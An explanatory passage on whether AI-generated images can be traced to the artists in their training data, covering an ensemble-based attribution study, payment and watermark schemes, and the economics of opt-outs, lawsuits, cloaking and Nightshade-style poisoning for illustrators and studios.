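Training a separate model without each artist would cost too much, so Dai and Gifford built models from independent parts and averaged their outputs. Each part was trained on a different selection of artists. To remove an artist, they switched off every part trained on that artist's work. If there are twelve parts and each artist's work goes into a different set of six, switching off one artist's six parts leaves at least one part trained on each of the other artists. Twelve parts allow 924 such sets, enough for the 744 artists in one of the tests. The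 usual method of retraining without each artist would need 744 new models.

They trained 24 of these models on sets of 256 to 162,770 pictures. The more pictures a model was trained on, the less its output changed when they left out one picture, all the pictures of one person or all the work of one artist. They also trained 1,282 ordinary models, without separate parts, on small sets of handwritten digits and found the same pattern.

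Finding the most similar training picture did not reliably show whose work a generated image depended on. With a model trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to one generated image was a painting that may be by Robert Campin, and removing all of Campin's work changed the image considerably. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left that image largely unchanged. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, written for people who license images, points out that disputes over generated pictures have relied on resemblance as evidence.

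An AI-generated picture may depend on thousands of artists even though it doesn't depend on any one of them, just as votes decide a large election even though removing one almost never changes the result. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that "The connection itself has disappeared" between a picture and its sources.

The evidence on artists comes from only two of the 24 models, and the largest dataset was thousands of times smaller than those used to train commercial generators. Dai and Gifford tested written prompts on photographs of faces and did not test prompts with artists' names. Leaving all of Greg Rutkowski's work out of the training data could make a large difference when someone asks for a picture in his style. The study also provides little evidence about a model that a mimic has fine-tuned on twenty pictures by one person. Commercial generators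 can also produce near-copies of training pictures, though Dai and Gifford cite a rate of around one in a million.

They suggest that developers could use untraceable outputs to deny having had access to a work. A copyright owner normally has to show that access. The defence looks weak if the owner can find the work in the training data, as the studios may be able to do with Midjourney's.

The study makes it hard to justify paying one artist a fee for each ordinary picture a base model generates. Other methods of scoring influence don't solve this problem. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), a paper on music generators, cites a finding that the same training tracks can rank at the top for different songs, so the scores may reflect the method rather than the song. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which proposes a faster way to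 calculate such scores, warns that the scores alone don't show that anyone deserves compensation.

A developer can more easily pay for the pictures it trains on. It could divide a fixed sum among everyone in the dataset, as an image library's fund does, and pay extra when a user names an artist or uploads one of their pictures, since the company can log both. Adobe is trying to make generated images traceable to training pictures by adding invisible watermarks to the training pictures, which the model then reproduces in its output (Adobe Research's *TokenTrace at CVPR 2026*). This works only if the developer wants to know whom to pay, and it doesn't help with models that have already learned from unmarked pictures.

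### One illustrator and one film studio

| Strategy | What it covers | What makes it work | Cost | Past copying | Likely income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Work that a developer can match to the refusal | Courts and regulators in the EU, mostly goodwill elsewhere | Little per site, but there are many sites | No effect | None directly |
| Blocking or charging crawlers | Pages on that site, but not copies elsewhere | The blocking service | Low | No effect | A few dollars for a portfolio |
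| Licence | Works named in the contract | Contract law | Low through a library, high alone | The deal may settle old claims | Cents per picture, or millions for a catalogue |
| Lawsuit | Works named in the claim | A court | Very high unless others share it | Can bring compensation | Uncertain; about $3,000 per book from Anthropic |
| Cloak | Each file, until someone cleans it | The perturbation | Minutes per picture and some visible marks | No effect | None, but may protect commissions |
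| Poison | Models that train on it without filtering it out | The perturbation | As for a cloak, plus legal risk | No effect | None known |

A studio can use expensive alternatives to poisoning. It can license thousands of works together, have its lawyers inspect a developer's data, and sue over generated pictures that show characters a court can recognise. It also has less need to poison its work, because developers already have to take its lawsuits seriously.

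A freelance illustrator has little to gain from negotiating alone. Her best options are probably a platform that blocks crawlers by default, an opt-out that gives her rights in Europe, and membership of any group that can claim or bargain for her. If she worries about people mimicking her style, which none of these would stop, she can also cloak her images. These measures don't conflict, and in the EU an opt-out even helps create a market for licences, because developers have little reason to pay for pictures they may legally copy for free.

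### Does poison make licences more attractive?

Nightshade's makers hope to make scraping cost more than paying. Put simply, a developer saves money by buying a licence if

P < F + qL + R

where P is the price of the licence, F the cost of filtering scraped pictures, q the chance that poison gets through and spoils a training run, L the resulting loss, and R the expected cost of lawsuits.

Suppose a billion pictures cost one cent each, so the licence price P is $10 million. Running a detector over them might cost about $5,600 in computing. If poison were certain to ruin a run as expensive as the first Stable Diffusion's, the developer would lose another $600,000. These two costs add up to only about 6% of the licence price. For a run costing $100 million, a 10% chance of total loss would justify the licence, but a developer that can go back to a saved copy of the model wouldn't lose everything.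 A 1% chance of a settlement the size of Anthropic's adds $15 million to R, more than the licence costs. On these assumptions, the threat of a lawsuit raises the price of pictures much more than the threat of poison does.

Nobody has established what share of published work artists would have to poison to change this. Even if the music service Poison Pill reached its target of 20% of independent music, a developer that could detect all the protected files would still have the other 80% and wouldn't have to negotiate. The share would have to be much higher, or the poison much harder to detect. An artist might be able to poison a much higher share of her own new work. A company that specifically wanted her style would then have some reason to ask her for clean files, unless it could learn the style from her older pictures.

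No AI company appears to have said publicly that poisoning led it to buy a licence, though a company might keep quiet to avoid encouraging more poisoning. The known deals have other explanations. Universal's and Warner's deals with Udio settled lawsuits, and picture libraries offer large, well-labelled collections that developers would otherwise have to assemble themselves. OpenAI was licensing pictures from Shutterstock in 2021, more than two years before Nightshade was released.
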